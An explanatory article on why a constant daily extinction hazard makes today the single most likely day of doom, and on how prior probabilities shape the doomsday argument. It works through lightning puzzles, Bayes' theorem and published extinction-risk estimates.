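# Why a constant daily risk makes today the most likely day of doom, and how the prior probability shapes doomsday arguments

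## Background: hazards, dates and prior probabilities

If humanity runs the same small risk of extinction every day, the most likely day for extinction is today, followed by tomorrow, then the day after, and so on. This is true however small the daily risk is, even though today is no more dangerous than any other day. The result is elementary probability, but it sounds like a warning and is easy to confuse with the doomsday argument, a much-disputed philosophical argument whose defenders hold that humanity will probably end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Writers on both subjects often call human extinction "doom", and "the probability of doom" can refer to several quite different quantities. How worried anyone should be by either the result or the argument depends heavily on the probabilities they start from.

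The post *a poisson process paradox*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces a harmless version of the puzzle from a book by the psychologist Steven Pinker. Lightning strikes a certain house at random about once a month, so the chance of a strike is roughly 3% every day. If lightning hits the house on Monday, the next strike is most likely to come on Tuesday, with a probability of 0.03. For the next strike to come on Wednesday, lightning must miss the house on Tuesday (0.97) and hit it on Wednesday (0.03), which has a probability of 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0291. The probability falls to 0.0282 for Thursday, 0.0274 for Friday, and just over 1% for the thirtieth day. Pinker asked a hundred internet users which day was most likely. Five picked the next day, nineteen picked a day a month away, and sixty-seven said every day had the same chance.

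Those sixty-seven had hold of something true, since the chance of *a* strike really is the same every day. What falls from day to day is the chance that a given day brings the *next* strike. It has to fall eventually, because an endless run of days cannot all have the same positive probability without the total exceeding 1. In the case of extinction the trap is deeper. Extinction can happen only once, so the telltale word "next" drops out of the question altogether. (The count also starts a day earlier. Monday's lightning has already struck, whereas today is still open.)

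### Hazards and dates

The *hazard* of a period is the chance that doom happens in that period, given that it has not happened before. The *date distribution* gives, for each day, the probability as seen from now that doom falls on that day.

Suppose 1,000 planets each face a hazard of 10% a day, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple. On day one, 100 planets perish and 900 remain. On day two the hazard is still 10%, so 90 of the 900 perish. Those 90 are 10% of the planets that reached day two, which is the hazard on that day, and 9% of the original 1,000, which is the probability that the date distribution assigns to day two. The 9% is the right number for someone who asks on the morning of day one when the end will come.

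The probability that doom falls on a given day is therefore the chance of surviving until that day multiplied by the hazard on it. When the hazard is constant, the earliest day is the most likely because the chance of surviving until each later day is smaller. People on the 900 surviving planets who wake up on day two have already survived day one, so they assign 10% to day two and 9% to day three. Survivors on each later day will likewise find that the current day is the most likely.

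Knowing that the first day is the most likely does little to help predict when doom will come. Statisticians commonly describe the typical value of an uncertain quantity by its mode, median or mean, and here the three differ widely. The *mode* is the single most probable value. The *median* is the halfway point, here the first day by which doom is at least as likely as not to have happened. The *mean* is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities. With a hazard of 10% a day, the mode is day one, the median is day seven and the mean is day ten.

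The gap widens with smaller hazards. The blog post *Most likely is not likely* gives the example of a 120-sided die rolled until it shows a one. The most likely number of rolls (the mode) is one, because stopping on the first roll has a probability of 1/120 and stopping on any later roll is less likely. But 1/120 is under 1%, and the median is 83 rolls and the mean is 120.

### Bayes' theorem

So far we have treated the hazard as known, but nobody knows the hazard of human extinction, so people have to form beliefs about it and revise them as evidence comes in. The *prior* is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before taking a particular piece of evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Although "likelihood" and "probability" are interchangeable in ordinary English,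 in statistics the likelihood is never the probability of the hypothesis, and confusing the two causes many mistakes in this subject.

Bayes' theorem connects the three. It is easiest to use with odds, for two rival hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E (the upright bar means "given"):

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

In words, the posterior odds are the ratio of the likelihoods times the prior odds.

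The astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983) illustrated this form of the theorem in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* with a barn that is losing wheat. On theory A, mice take a large share of the lost wheat, and on theory B, rats take almost all of it. The two theories seem equally plausible, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The investigator sets a trap, and the first animal caught is a mouse. Carter gives no exact figures, but suppose the probability that the first catch is a mouse is 90% on theory A and 10% on theory B. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1 and the probability of theory A rises from 50% to 90%.

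Suppose a second investigator sees the same mouse but had strong reasons to blame rats, and so had put the odds on the mouse theory at 1 to 99. Multiplying by the same factor of 9 gives odds of 9 to 99, a posterior of about 8%. The two investigators still disagree because their priors were different. Reading the 90% likelihood as the probability of the mouse theory would give roughly the right answer for the first investigator, by luck, but a badly wrong one for the second.

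Carter told the story to show that likelihoods must allow for how the evidence was obtained. Suppose the trap is an ordinary mousetrap, which can hardly ever catch a rat. Then the first catch would almost certainly be a mouse on either theory (unless mice were very rare), so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the investigator learns almost nothing. Carter's "anthropic principle" extends this warning to observers themselves, because the conditions needed for us to exist and make observations limit what we could have observed, just as the trap limits what can be caught.

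Prior and posterior are also relative terms. The first investigator's 90% is a posterior with respect to the mouse, and it becomes the prior for whatever turns up in the trap the next night. Anyone using a "prior probability" therefore has to check which evidence it already includes.

### Three quantities called "the prior probability of doom"

"Prior probability" can mean the daily hazard assumed in a calculation, the weights given to rival hypotheses (such as different hazards or different totals for the number of humans who will ever live), or the probability that doom ever happens. These numbers can differ enormously, even for one person with consistent views.

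In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) recalled that he was initially inclined to put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, before the doomsday argument helped to raise his estimate to 40%. If the initial 5% came from a hazard that is the same every day, which Leslie does not assume, the risk of extinction today would be about one in 3.6 million.

If the same hazard continues, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving each further 500 years. Those chances multiply, so the probability of survival is about 60% over 5,000 years and about 0.6% over 50,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. The same unchanged assumption about the hazard therefore gives doom a probability of one in 3.6 million today, 5% over the next 500 years and 1 over all time.

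The same reasoning applies to any constant daily hazard h above zero, not just Leslie's figure. The chance of surviving n days is (1 − h)^n, which approaches zero as n grows. Anyone who thinks humanity might last forever must therefore believe that the hazard may already be zero, or that it may fall towards zero fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever.

Evidence can shift the weights given to different hypotheses about a hazard. If a calculation stipulates a hazard of one in a million, no observation can change that number within the calculation. But if someone gives a 90% weight to a low hazard and a 10% weight to a high one, each uneventful year slightly increases the weight on the low hazard, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the increase.

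Writers on the doomsday argument usually assign prior probabilities to values of N, the total number of humans who will ever live. Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, write this prior as P(N), with one probability for each possible total. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), simplifies to two totals, giving 5% to 200 billion humans and 95% to 200 trillion. He calls such a prior the *empirical* prior, since it should reflect whatever people know about nuclear war, germ warfare and other dangers. The 5% is the probability of "doom soon", where "soon" is measured in births rather than time. Humanity might reach a total of 200 billion within a couple of thousand years or only after millions, depending on how many people are alive at a time and how long they live.

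Bostrom's *FAQ* on the doomsday argument distinguishes the ordinary, dreadful sense of "doom" from a technical one, in which doomsday is the moment when nobody is left in our *reference class*, the group of observers among whom we count ourselves. If we define that group narrowly enough, humanity could reach doomsday in the technical sense by evolving into something better.

### The doomsday argument

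The doomsday argument treats a person's place in history as evidence about N, the total number of humans who will ever live. About 60 billion humans have lived so far, so anyone alive now has a *birth rank*, or position in the order of all human births, of around 60 billion. If 200 billion humans ever live, that rank is about 30% of the way through the sequence, which is unremarkable. If 200 trillion ever live, it is within the first 0.03%, which would be very surprising in the argument as *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) presents it. Proponents reason as if they had been drawn at random from all the humans who will ever exist, and they conclude that considering their birth rank should raise the probability of the smaller total.

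Carter was the first to think of the argument but did not publish it. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the scientific literature on the far future, dates the idea to the early 1980s. The 1983 paper with the barn contains only a hint of it, in the discussion printed afterwards, where Carter remarks that a man-made ecological disaster might well be a subject for the anthropic principle. Leslie heard rumours of the idea through the physicist Frank Tipler, reconstructed it, and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print. The physicist Holger Bech Nielsen published a version in the same year, though Bostrom suspects that Tipler may have influenced Nielsen too. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott independently arrived at another version and published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Gott used the age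 of the species instead of birth ranks and calculated, with 95% confidence, that humanity's total lifespan would be between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

Carter eventually put the conclusion in writing. In *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, a talk at the Collège de France, Carter (2004) called it "rather obvious" that our civilisation is unlikely to contain far more people in the future than it has so far. Carter added that this could come about through a gradual decline in population instead of a catastrophe. The decline could be long, but it would have to begin even sooner than a catastrophe would.

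In the constant-hazard puzzle, we assume a hazard and calculate the probability of each date from it, without using any evidence. The doomsday argument starts with uncertainty about how long humanity will last and uses an observation to revise it, which requires Bayes' theorem. As Kopf and colleagues explain, we want to know the probability of an early end given that we live now, but the argument directly supplies the probability that we would live now given an early end. Getting from this likelihood to the posterior requires a prior over N, and they point out that there is no prior everyone accepts.

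## Why a constant daily chance makes today the most likely day

The constant-hazard result avoids the dispute over priors because it takes the hazard as given. It needs four premises. Days are whole and equal in length, and today (day 1) is just beginning. Humanity is alive at the start of today. Doom can happen only once. The hazard is the same known number p, between 0 and 1, on every day that humanity reaches.

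### From the hazard to the dates

The probability of doom today is p, because that is what the hazard means on a day humanity has certainly reached. For doom to come tomorrow, humanity must first survive today, with probability 1 − p, and then perish tomorrow, with probability p. Multiplying the two gives p(1 − p). Doom on day three requires surviving two days and perishing on the next, which gives p(1 − p)^2. In general:

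P(doom on day k) = p(1 − p)^(k − 1)

Mathematicians call this the *geometric distribution*, because each term is a fixed multiple of the one before it. Here the multiple is 1 − p, which is less than 1, so each day is less probable than the day before, and day 1 is the most probable. Today's probability exceeds tomorrow's by p − p(1 − p), or p^2.

Textbooks usually derive the formula from repeated trials such as coin tosses. Random Services' *The Geometric Distribution*, part of an online probability textbook, starts with an endless series of independent trials and works out how likely each one is to bring the first success. This is slightly awkward for extinction, since the trials stop at the first "success". But the textbook also has a second derivation, which uses only the hazard and doesn't require imagining any days after doom. Let H(k) be the probability that humanity is still alive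 at the start of day k. The probability of doom on day k is p × H(k). This is also how much H drops over that day, H(k) − H(k + 1). Setting the two equal gives H(k + 1) = (1 − p) × H(k). Humanity is alive at the start of day 1, so H(1) = 1 and H(k) = (1 − p)^(k − 1). Multiplying by p gives the same formula as before.

We can check that these falling probabilities come from equal hazards. The hazard on day k is the probability that doom comes on day k, p(1 − p)^(k − 1), divided by the probability that humanity reaches day k, (1 − p)^(k − 1). Both shrink by the same factor each day, so the hazard is always p. For example, seen from day 1, a planet with a hazard of 10% a day has a 13.5% chance of reaching day 20 and a 1.35% chance of perishing that day, and 1.35 is 10% of 13.5. Perishing on day 20 is less likely than perishing on day 1 only because the planet may not survive until day 20.

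### Why it is always today

So far, today is the most likely day as seen from this morning. The stronger claim is that the present day is *always* the most likely. Suppose humanity survives m days and somebody repeats the calculation the next morning. They want the probability that doom comes on the k-th day of a new count, which is day m + k of the old one. To get it, they divide the old probability of that day by the probability of having survived the first m days:

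P(doom on day m + k | survived m days) = p(1 − p)^(m + k − 1) / (1 − p)^m = p(1 − p)^(k − 1)

The m cancels, so the survivors face the same distribution that people faced on day 1, now counted from their own present day. Such a process is called *memoryless* because its future prospects do not depend on how long it has already lasted.

OpenStax's *Geometric Distribution* gives the example of a baseball player who gets a hit in 20% of attempts and has just failed ten times in a row. The failures don't affect the player's later chances, so the probability that the next hit comes on the third attempt from now is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%, the same as for a player at the start of the season. OpenStax adds that the model cannot account for learning. It therefore doesn't fit a batter who improves with practice or a civilisation that gets better at avoiding catastrophes, because the chance of a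 hit or a catastrophe changes over time.

Each day can be the most likely day of doom when it arrives because the ranking changes every morning. On Monday morning, Monday has probability p and Tuesday has the slightly smaller probability p(1 − p), since humanity might not survive Monday. If Monday passes safely, Tuesday's probability rises to p. The probability of doom "today" is therefore p every morning, so a person who repeated the calculation daily for fifty years would never find a reason to become more or less alarmed.

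Random Services also proves the converse, that a memoryless process in whole days must have a constant hazard. Let G(n) be the probability of surviving n days. If the process is memoryless, people who have survived m days have the same chance of surviving n more as people starting afresh, so G(m + n) = G(m) × G(n). Then G(n) = G(1)^n, so the chance of surviving each new day is always G(1). Anyone who thinks that humanity's long survival has made it safer, or that a catastrophe is overdue, has therefore dropped the assumption of a known, constant hazard. They may have good reasons to, but it no longer follows automatically that today is the most likely day.

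### Pinker's lightning puzzle

The lightning puzzle, from Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, is the same calculation with p = 0.03 and Tuesday as day 1. The formula gives the same falling probabilities that Pinker worked out one day at a time, yet only five of Pinker's hundred internet users chose Tuesday. (Pinker accounts for ninety-one of the hundred answers.)

Sixty-seven chose "every day has the same chance". In the passage, which the blog post *Why randomness doesn't always look random* quotes, Pinker replies that the next strike would then be as likely on a given day in the distant future as on a given day next month, so a thousand-year gap would be no more surprising than a gap of a few weeks. But with a 3% chance of a strike each day, the probability of going even one year without one is about one in 67,000.

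An earlier post on the same blog, *When is lightning most likely to strike again?* (2012), set the puzzle a day before giving the answer, and several readers made the same mistake in the comments. Some suspected a trap involving the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result a different result is due. Others pointed out that lightning has no memory, and concluded that any day is as likely as any other. Lightning does have no memory, but that only makes the *hazard* the same every day, and a constant hazard makes the next strike more likely to come on any given day than on any later one. A commenter on the follow-up post explained this with coins. After three heads in a row, the next head is most likely to come on the very next toss, with a probability of 1/2, compared with only 1/4 for the toss after that. This doesn't commit the gambler's fallacy, because the calculation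 doesn't use the three earlier heads.

The sixty-seven would have been right about a similar question. Suppose we learn that lightning struck the house exactly once in a certain month. Random Services shows that the strike is then equally likely to have come on any day of that month. In a 30-day month, a single strike requires one day with a strike and 29 days without, so its probability is p(1 − p)^29 whichever day it falls on. Perhaps the words "one strike a month" led some people to picture a month with exactly one strike.

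This reasoning does not carry over to extinction. The first of the month can have the only strike only if the next 29 days are quiet, but doom on the first day doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. So even if we knew that doom would come within the next 30 days, the first day would still be the most likely. With a hazard of 3% a day, its probability would be 5.0%, against 2.1% for the thirtieth day. The difference shrinks as the hazard gets smaller. At one in a million a day, the thirtieth day is only about 0.003% less likely than the first, in relative terms.

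The nineteen people who picked a day a month away probably confused the average wait with the most likely one. At 3% a day the average wait is 33 days, but the thirtieth day is less than half as likely as Tuesday. They may also have expected random events to be fairly evenly spaced, as many people do. As a graduate student, Pinker worked in a laboratory where listeners pressed a key whenever they heard a beep. When the beeps came in bursts, the listeners ran out of the booth to complain that the machine was broken, even though they knew the beeps came at random times. A constant hazard produces such bursts because short gaps are more common than long ones.

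Pinker makes a mistake of his own when he writes that the probabilities go down exponentially, "accelerating at an accelerating rate". The decline slows down. The probability drops by 0.0009 from Tuesday to Wednesday, by 0.000873 from Wednesday to Thursday and by about 0.000847 from Thursday to Friday. Each drop is 97% of the one before, because we are taking 3% off a shrinking amount. The phrase may have come from exponential growth, which does accelerate. Even if the drops stayed at 0.0009, the probability would reach zero in 34 days, and the house could never go longer than that without a strike.

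### How much of today is left

In the extinction version of the puzzle, the count starts today, but part of today has usually passed already. Two readers of the 2012 post argued over this. One claimed that if no strike has come yet today, today is still more likely than tomorrow. The other asked whether that would be true a second before midnight. The first replied that in the puzzle, a day is an indivisible unit. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't settle whether today is still the most likely day at a particular time of day.

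To find out, suppose that the hazard is constant within the day as well as from day to day, and that a fraction f of today remains. The chance of surviving a whole day is 1 − p, so the chance of surviving the rest of today is (1 − p)^f. This gives:

P(doom in the rest of today) = 1 − (1 − p)^f

P(doom tomorrow) = p(1 − p)^f

Today is ahead if the first probability is larger than the second. With ln for the natural logarithm, that happens when

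f > ln(1 + p) / −ln(1 − p)

For a small p, the right-hand side is very close to 1 − p, so today is ahead only until about a fraction p of it has passed. We can see roughly why without logarithms. At the start of the day, today has probability p and leads tomorrow by p^2, which is a fraction p of today's probability, so the lead is gone once about that fraction of the day has passed.

With a hazard of 10% a day, doom is more likely in the rest of today than tomorrow until about 2:17 a.m. With a hazard of 3%, this is true until about 12:43 a.m., and with a hazard of one in a million, only until 0.09 seconds after midnight. By noon, doom is about twice as likely tomorrow as in the rest of today.

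The cutoff is easy to get wrong. Another reader of the 2012 post, using a daily chance of 0.032854, put it at 1 minute and 33 seconds past midnight. The reader had subtracted tomorrow's probability, 0.031775, from today's, 0.032854, and treated the difference, 0.001079, as a fraction of a day. But the difference is an amount of probability, and today's total probability is only 0.032854. Today therefore stays more likely than tomorrow for 0.001079 / 0.032854 of a day, which is about 3.3%, or 47 minutes. A commenter on the follow-up post correctly said that today is the most likely day if less than about 0.03 of it has passed.

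The simplest fix is to let "today" mean the next 24 hours and "tomorrow" the 24 hours after that. Both periods are then full days, and the result holds exactly at any time of day.

The argument also works for units of time other than a day. With a constant hazard, the next hour is the most likely hour and the next year is the most likely year. As the unit shrinks, the geometric distribution approaches the continuous exponential distribution, whose curve is highest at the present instant. But the comparison only holds between periods of equal length. With a small hazard, today is more likely than any other single day but much less likely than the week that follows it.

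### Why endless days cannot all be equally likely

If the future has no last day, standard probability theory does not allow us to give every future day the same probability of doom, even if we have no idea when doom will come. *Uniform probability in cosmology* (Wenmackers, 2023) gives the proof for a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number, which has the same structure. The proof relies on an axiom called *countable additivity*. If we can number the possible outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and only one of them can happen, then the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some ticket has to win the lottery, so the sum must be 1. Equal probabilities cannot add up to 1, because the sum grows without limit if each probability is positive, however small, and is zero if each probability is zero.

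The mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought the axiom was at fault. A lottery in which all tickets are equally likely to win seems conceivable, and he found it strange that a formal rule should forbid it. In a passage quoted in Bartha's *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (2004), de Finetti complains that the axiom compels us to give "practically the entire probability" to some finite set of outcomes. He therefore kept additivity only for finite collections of outcomes. Each ticket then has a probability of zero, although one is certain to win.

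Kerkvliet and Meester (2014) explain in *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* that every finite set of numbers then has a probability of zero as well. Applied to doom, this means a zero probability of doom in the next century, the next million years or the next trillion, even though doom is certain to come some day. Someone who claims to have no idea when doom will come is therefore very confident that it won't come in any of those periods.

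Bartha also describes a betting argument against de Finetti's solution. If a ticket has no chance of winning, it should be fair to promise its holder a dollar if it wins, without charging for the promise. A person who does this for every ticket is certain to lose a dollar, because one ticket will win.

There are other ways to keep the tickets equal. Bartha suggests that any two tickets can be equally likely compared with each other, even if neither has a probability of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *God's Lottery* describes a proposal to give each ticket an infinitesimal probability, above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Wenmackers concludes that a fair infinite lottery is impossible under the standard axioms but possible under some other theories of probability.

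We do not have to settle this to know that today is the most likely day. We assumed that the hazard p is an ordinary positive number, so the probability of doom today is p, and the probability of doom tomorrow is p(1 − p), which is smaller. This comparison does not require an axiom about infinite sums. Someone who gives every day a probability of zero, or an infinitesimal one, has assumed a different hazard.

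The philosophers Howson and Urbach, whom Bartha quotes, argue that any actual process for picking a whole number would favour the low ones. Waiting for doom under a constant hazard is one such process. Bartha replies that a person who knows nothing about the process might still treat all the numbers alike. That may be reasonable for the lottery, but anyone who assumes a constant hazard knows how the process works.

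If there is a last possible day for doom, all the days can be equally likely, but the hazard then has to rise, so the objection still fails. Suppose doom must come within 30 days and each day has a probability of 1/30. The hazard is 1/30 on the first day, 1/29 on the second and 1/2 on the twenty-ninth, and anyone who reaches the thirtieth is certain to die that day.

The proof that endless days cannot be equally likely also does not show, by itself, that the most likely day is near. *Most likely is not likely* starts from the fact that the probabilities of all the possible extinction dates must add up to 1, and calls it "pretty obvious" that the most likely date is not far from now. But if humanity were completely safe until the year 3000 and faced a constant hazard from then on, the probabilities would still add up to 1, and the most likely day would be the first day of 3000.

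## How a very small daily chance removes the alarm

The most likely day of doom can still be very unlikely. If someone rolls the 120-sided die until it shows a one, the best single guess for the number of rolls is one, but that guess will be wrong 119 times out of 120. The chance of needing exactly 83 rolls, the median, is only 0.42%, about half the chance of needing exactly one, even though 83 sounds like a more sensible prediction. Any guess at the exact number is very likely to be wrong, because the probability is spread over hundreds of numbers.

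Facing a constant daily risk of doom is like rolling a die with many more sides each day. Below are the results for three daily risks, including how much more likely doom is today than on the same date next year, in relative terms.

| Daily hazard | Doom today | Doom within a century | Median wait | Today's lead over the same date next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 97% | 19 years | 3.7% |
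| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 3.6% | 1,900 years | 0.04% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.004% | 1.9 million years | 0.00004% |

Today is the most likely day of doom in every row. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 a day, humanity would have only an even chance of lasting 19 years, which would be an emergency. At one in a million, doom would take about 2,700 years to arrive on average, so a person who expected it today because today is the most likely day would almost certainly be wrong. At one in a billion, the median wait is about as long as the genus *Homo* has existed. Today ranks first in all three cases, so anyone who finds the ranking itself alarming ought to be equally alarmed by each of them, when the emergency in the first case comes from the size of the hazard.

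As the daily hazard p falls, today's lead over tomorrow, which is p^2, shrinks even faster than the probability of doom today. Dividing the hazard by a thousand makes doom today a thousand times less probable but makes the lead a million times smaller. At a hazard of one in a million, the lead is one in a trillion. In a raffle where a million people hold one ticket each, except for one person who holds two, that person is more likely to win than anybody else but will almost certainly lose. Today's advantage over tomorrow is far smaller than the advantage the second ticket gives.

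### The most likely period depends on how we divide time

So far we have divided the future into equal periods, and the first of them always comes out on top. But people often think about the future in steps that get longer: the next week, the next few months, the next few years, the next century. Suppose each period ends ten times as far away as the one before. With a hazard of one in a million a day, the probabilities are:

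| Days from now | Roughly | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | the next ten days | 0.001% |
| 11–100 | up to 3 months | 0.009% |
| 101–1,000 | 3 months to 2.7 years | 0.09% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2.7 to 27 years | 0.9% |
| 10,001–100,000 | 27 to 270 years | 8.5% |
| 100,001–1,000,000 | 270 to 2,700 years | 53.7% |
| 1,000,001–10,000,000 | 2,700 to 27,000 years | 36.8% |
| Later | | 0.005% |

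Now the first period is one of the least likely. From the second row to the third, for example, the number of days grows tenfold while the probability that doom falls on any given day hardly changes, so the period's total probability grows about tenfold. The totals keep growing until humanity's chance of surviving to the later days is too small for the greater number of days to make up for it.

We can find the peak exactly by treating time as continuous. For a small p, the probability that doom comes in a short interval of length dt, starting t days from now, is very nearly p e^(−pt) dt. Let x be the natural logarithm of t. Equal steps in x are equal *ratios* of t, which is what we want, and a small step dx covers t dx days. Replacing dt with t dx gives the density of the logarithm of the waiting time:

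g(x) = p t e^(−pt)

The factor t makes this rise and the factor e^(−pt) makes it fall. Its slope with respect to t is p(1 − pt)e^(−pt), which is positive before t = 1/p and negative afterwards, so the peak is at 1/p days, which is also the average wait. For a daily hazard of one in a million, that is about 2,700 years from now. The most probable tenfold period, whatever its starting point, runs from about 700 to 7,000 years from now and contains 70% of the probability.

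Biologists use this change of scale to read average times off a graph. *Single-channel kinetics of BK (Slo1) channels*, a paper on proteins that open and close to let potassium through cell membranes, illustrates it with a million simulated closures lasting one millisecond on average. The number of closures per microsecond of duration is highest for the shortest closures and falls from there. If we instead count the closures in bins that widen in proportion to duration, the count peaks at one millisecond. *Allosteric activation of vinculin by talin* applies the same method to the time a protein takes to detach, and finds two peaks because two processes with different average times are involved.

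Doom is most likely either today or in about 2,700 years, depending on how we divide time into the periods we compare. The median is the same either way, with half the probability in the first 693,147 days. The chance of doom within the next century is also the same, at 3.6%.

### Published estimates as daily hazards

Estimates of extinction risk usually cover a year, a century or longer. To convert a risk R over n days into a daily hazard h, we solve 1 − R = (1 − h)^n for h:

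h = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n)

When R is small, this is close to R/n. The conversion assumes the hazard is the same on every day of the period. If it isn't, h is only an average, and the hazard today could be much higher or lower.

For example, Bostrom reports in *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* that Leslie surveyed a wide range of threats and, before applying the doomsday argument, put the risk of extinction within 200 years at something like 5%, which averages about 7 in 10 million a day. (Leslie elsewhere recalled the estimate as 5% within five centuries, which would make the daily risk two and a half times smaller.) But the threats on Bostrom's list include nanotechnological weapons and future physics experiments. If most of the 5% came from dangers like these, which do not exist yet, the risk today would be well below the average, and today might not be the most likely day of doom.

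A constant hazard is easier to defend for natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that a constant rate fits the fossil record of many other groups of species well. From the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived, they conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000. These are upper bounds, so the true risk could be much smaller. However, *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field by ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the lowest bound does not allow for how a natural disaster might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

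The bounds also leave out dangers that our ancestors never faced, and those can change quickly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the lower of Kennedy's odds gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year, more than four times the highest natural bound. If all of that risk fell within the thirteen days of the crisis, it was 1 in 39,000 a day.

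Forecasts can cover every cause of extinction at once. About 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had answered jzima's question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) by October 2025, and their combined forecast was 1%. By August 2026 Metaculus users put the risk at 2%, which doubles the daily hazard. These figures may be less reliable than the site's forecasts of ordinary events, because forecasters have little to gain from correctly predicting extinction when nobody would be left to give them credit. Estimates also depend heavily on the exact question. Metaculus users gave a 33% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100.

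*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction, one that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. If AI advances rapidly by 2030, their median estimate is 15% by 2100. For catastrophes related to AI, the experts also gave chances for earlier dates, which lets us check whether their answers fit a constant hazard. In the rapid scenario, the medians are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If each date means the end of that year, the average hazard is about 6 in a million a day until 2050 and about 3 in a million after that. In the scenario with slow progress, the medians are 0.08%, 1% and 2%, so the daily hazard averages about 0.5 in a million until 2030, 1.3 in a million from then until 2050, and 0.6 in a million after that.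 The hazard isn't constant in either scenario, although medians across many experts need not match any one expert's views.

A probability without an end date cannot be converted into a daily chance. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023 and asked about outcomes like human extinction in several ways, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The median answer to most versions was 5%, whether the question covered the next 100 years or had no time limit. Any constant daily chance of doom makes doom certain eventually, so researchers who gave 5% for all time cannot have assumed one, unless they expected something other than AI to end humanity first.

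The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of "existential catastrophe" in the coming century at one in six. That category is wider than extinction because it includes a permanent collapse with survivors. In their review, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it reasonable to regard the estimate as partly guesswork.

| Event | Published figure | Average daily hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction, bound from the genus *Homo* | Below 1 in 870,000 a year | Below 1 in 320 million |
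| Natural extinction, most cautious bound from *Homo sapiens* | Below 1 in 14,000 a year | Below 1 in 5.1 million |
| Extinction before 2100, Metaculus, October 2025 | 1% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| Extinction within 200 years, Leslie | About 5% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Existential catastrophe within a century, Ord | 1 in 6 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI advances rapidly, median expert | 15% | 1 in 170,000 |

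The rows cover different events, so they are not competing estimates of one number. Even the highest average is only about 6 in a million per day. Someone could accept any of these averages and worry a good deal about the century without having reason to expect doom today.

### Small does not mean negligible

If a hazard has a one-in-a-million chance each day of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 0.000001 × 8,000,000,000, or 8,000 a day. This is the average of the two possible outcomes for a day, no deaths and eight billion deaths, weighted by their probabilities. On almost every day, the actual number is zero. Judged by the average, the hazard is as bad as a disease that reliably kills 8,000 people a day, or 2.9 million a year.

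The physicist Adrian Kent used this reasoning in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) to criticise safety claims about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Some people had speculated that its collisions might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would set off a reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this happening during the collider's planned ten years of operation was below 2 in 100 million, and called that bound safe. Kent pointed out that it still allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths. A second group's most cautious bound allowed for 60,000. Kent stressed that these were upper limits, not estimates, and the second group thought the theoretical arguments alone were enough to rule out a catastrophe.

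The first group also wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million runs of ten years each, and 50 million times the limit of 2 in 100 million per run is 1. If the hazard were constant and at that limit, the collider would be unlikely to destroy the Earth early on, but would have about a 63% chance of doing so at some point in the 500 million years.

Kent calculated that a risk of catastrophe would have to be as low as about 10^−15 a year to match established policy on radiation hazards, even without counting the lives of future generations. A hazard of one in a million a day is hundreds of billions of times higher, so a risk can be very improbable and still be far from acceptable by that standard. The standard is harsh for natural hazards such as asteroids, though, because radiation policies govern risks that people choose to create.

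The figure of 8,000 counts only people alive now, but extinction would also eliminate every later day of human history. With a constant daily hazard p, if humanity survives today, it can expect 1/p days in all, counting today. Making today perfectly safe would remove a probability p of losing those days, which adds p × 1/p = 1 day to humanity's expected future, whether the hazard is 1 in 10,000 or one in a billion. A reduction of a fixed size is worth more when the hazard is low, because the expected future is longer. Cutting today's hazard by one in ten million adds a tenth of a day if the hazard is one in a million, but only a thousandth of a day if it is 1 in 10,000.

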